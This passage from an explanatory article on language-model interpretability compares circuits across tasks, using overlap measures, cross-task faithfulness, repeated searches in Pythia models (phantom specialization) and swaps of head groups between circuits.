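| Naming a capital's country, run on naming a word's category | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The category circuit, which completes "diamonds, and other" with "gems", is much larger than the others. It also did moderately well on subject-verb agreement and on a test of gender bias. Its success with capitals could therefore come partly from its size.

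Overlap also counts every connection equally, although some matter far more than others. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer is often crucial. On subject-verb agreement, one fast search method returned circuits that recovered none of the model's performance until they had about 1,000 connections. The methods that avoided this problem all gave the input-to-MLP connection a high score. Two circuits can therefore share almost all their connections, yet one can fail because it lacks a crucial connection that the other has.

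### Formal and functional language tasks

The two measures disagreed more clearly in newer models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five formal tasks concerned the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" or giving the plural of an invented word. Five functional tasks, including IOI, Colored Objects and Greater-Than, required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation.

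Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a network dedicated to language, separate from the regions used for reasoning. If models were organised the same way, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another more than they resemble circuits for functional tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Median Jaccard index for connections | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
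| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap figures give little support to this idea. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by overlap, Greater-Than joined a group of grammar tasks, and the task of naming a word's category joined IOI and Colored Objects. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed one group, separate from every functional task. They conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms even though their circuits have few connections in common.

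That conclusion should be modest, because the typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The grouping shows that similar sets of circuits have some success on these tasks, but not that the circuits do the same job. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or individual neurons. But the whole-component circuits contained about a quarter of the model on average, and the neuron circuits were about as large, so both had more room for parts that help with many tasks.

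IOI and Colored Objects showed almost the opposite pattern. These two tasks and a task about the contents of boxes had an average overlap of 0.27, well above the median, but they were much less distinct as a group in cross-task faithfulness. The overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium therefore seems to persist to some extent in these models, but neither task's circuit seems to be a good substitute for the other's.

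Low overlap can also be misleading when circuits differ in size. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, compared with 3.00% for Colored Objects. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only about 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured the fraction of one circuit that appeared in the other, but this measure favours large circuits.

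### The contribution of general machinery

A circuit may succeed on another task because it contains parts that nearly every task needs. In a 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers. The connections common to all circuits ran mostly between MLP layers, throughout the model. Excluding this shared network reduced the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

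The same idea could make cross-task faithfulness more specific. An experimenter could first run only the connections common to many unrelated circuits, then add the rest of the circuit for task A and count only the improvement on task B. A large improvement would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than a high total score.

Components that every task needs are an even bigger problem for ablation. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing a task's own, so almost every pair of tasks would pass if such damage counted as evidence of a shared function. Cross-task faithfulness is a harder test because it keeps only the other task's circuit and disrupts the rest of the model. Removing components that every task needs can break a task, but those components alone may not be enough to perform it. This may help explain why most pairs in the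 2024 study had cross-task faithfulness near zero, although the two studies used different models and ways of finding circuits.

A circuit can also score high on a task because it leaves out components that hurt the answer. The isolated IOI circuit outperformed the full model for this reason on prompts where the circuit's algorithm should have failed. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's score on their measure rises when it captures helpful components but not when it captures harmful ones. A researcher would therefore learn little about negative mover heads, for example, from cross-task faithfulness.

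Even a score near 1 applies to the whole circuit, so it does not show which head in A's circuit does the job of which head in B's, or whether any head does the same job in both tasks.

### Phantom specialization

Knowing how much two searches on the *same* task overlap helps in judging whether the overlap between two different tasks is low. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target.

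The rule never changes, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They took three samples of prompts from each of four frequency bands and a mixed set, then searched for a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method goes through the connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the model's output.

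The results could easily pass for evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. Circuits for the same band overlapped more than circuits for different bands, by a small but statistically reliable margin. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare words were also larger. But the overlap was often low even within a band:

| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
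|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% |

In the largest model, circuits from two searches on the same task and kind of words typically had a Jaccard index of only 0.385. Yet in every model, circuits from one sample of prompts worked about as well on another sample from the same band, with an average accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original. An index of 0.4 between two different tasks in the largest model would therefore not be evidence of different mechanisms.

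The last column of the table tests whether the connections found for only one band do something specific to that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found for only one, and measured the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the connections' own condition}}$$

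In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, or 97.0% as much. The same number of random connections raised it by only 0.010. Connections specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. The researchers call this pattern *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

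These percentages describe added connections, and entire circuits sometimes transferred less well. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, those circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The added connections still transferred well on that task, with an efficiency of 94% to 99% across the three bands that the researchers could match for word length.

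A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give an answer memorised during training, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations in six models first confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and memorised answers on the MLP layers. The connections found for one behaviour gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.056. This control is useful, but two mechanisms that both relied on attention heads would have been harder to tell apart.

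The connections did have a slight advantage on their own condition in the copying task, of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. The researchers suspect their method of disrupting the rest of the model caused this advantage, because it disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. That is reasonable evidence for their explanation in the 160-million-parameter model, where the connections still raised accuracy by 0.127 after zeroing, both on their own condition and on the others. But in the three largest models, the connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004 after zeroing, which left almost no effect to compare.

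They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts with rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the model represents the answer similarly for both kinds of word, but not that it computes the answer the same way.

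The study provides less evidence of different heads sharing a role than its title might suggest. The copying heads (induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them) were mostly in the part of the circuit common to all conditions. Connections found for only one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. The search apparently selected different but interchangeable supporting connections each time, while the main components stayed the same. This variation is still a good reason to repeat a search several times before comparing two tasks. Keeping the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

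Results also depend on whether a study compares whole heads or individual connections. Many studies select heads and keep all of their outputs, including connections that the search did not select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the common core this way, its accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85, depending on the model. A circuit made of whole heads can appear to perform a task well even if the selected connections are not enough.

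### Exchanging groups of heads

Swapping one part of a circuit for its counterpart comes closer to testing a role. Tang and colleagues did this for two ways of placing an object in a box: an opening description ("the peach is in Box 1") and a later instruction ("Put the watch into Box 1"). The model then has to say what Box 1 contains. Using path patching, they traced one circuit for each operation and found four corresponding groups of heads:

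| Group | Where the heads act | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Binding heads | At the earlier mention of the box | Record the position of the object that belongs in the box |
| Lookup heads | At the box number in the question | Retrieve this position from the earlier mention |
| Position heads | At the last token | Pass the position to the mover heads |
| Mover heads | At the last token | Attend to the object and raise its logit |

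They measured overlap with a coefficient that divides the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller group:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller group, so it doesn't penalise groups for differing in size. One study found 10 binding heads in CodeLlama-13B for descriptions and 21 for "put" instructions. Even if all 10 had been among the 21, the Jaccard index would have been only 0.48, while the overlap coefficient would have been 1.

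Tang and colleagues tested whether two groups had the same function by replacing one group in one operation's circuit with the corresponding group from the other circuit. They set all heads outside the resulting circuit to their average outputs, then measured how often the right object was still among the model's top k predictions, where k is the number of right answers (two in this case). They adapted the method from Nikankin and colleagues' *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares circuits for visual and textual versions of the same tasks.

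In CodeLlama-13B, the mover heads overlapped most, but the binding heads were the most interchangeable, even though they had little overlap and acted at different places in the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the binding heads and the lookup heads both had little overlap. The binding heads could still stand in for each other, as could the position and mover heads. The lookup heads could not, and seemed to favour either the object from the description or the one from the instruction.

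In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues looked for the directions in the residual stream that carry an object's position at the last token. Directions selected for described objects worked just as well for objects that a "put" instruction had added, and vice versa. The two circuits begin with mostly different heads but later use the same code for position, which helps explain how those heads can feed the same process.

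The swap is good evidence about a role because the replacement heads must supply something that the rest of the circuit can use. It still needs a control that removes the group without replacing it, because if the circuit works nearly as well without the group, a successful swap is only weak evidence of what the replacement heads do. The result also applies to groups, so it doesn't show that any single binding head for descriptions is equivalent to one for instructions. Both operations also occur in the same kind of prompt, so positions are easier to match than they would be between two separate tasks.

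CodeLlama-13B usually named only the described object or only the added one, and gave the complete answer in only about 19% of cases, so Tang and colleagues used prompts on which its first predicted object was correct. The swap tests how the model retrieves each object, but not how it combines them into a full answer.

A similar exchange could help explain the result in GPT-2 XL. An experimenter could build a circuit for Colored Objects, replace its mover heads with the top mover heads from IOI, and see whether the model still names the right colour. If it did, but failed with random heads from the same layers, the two groups of mover heads could do the same job even though they have no top-ten heads in common.
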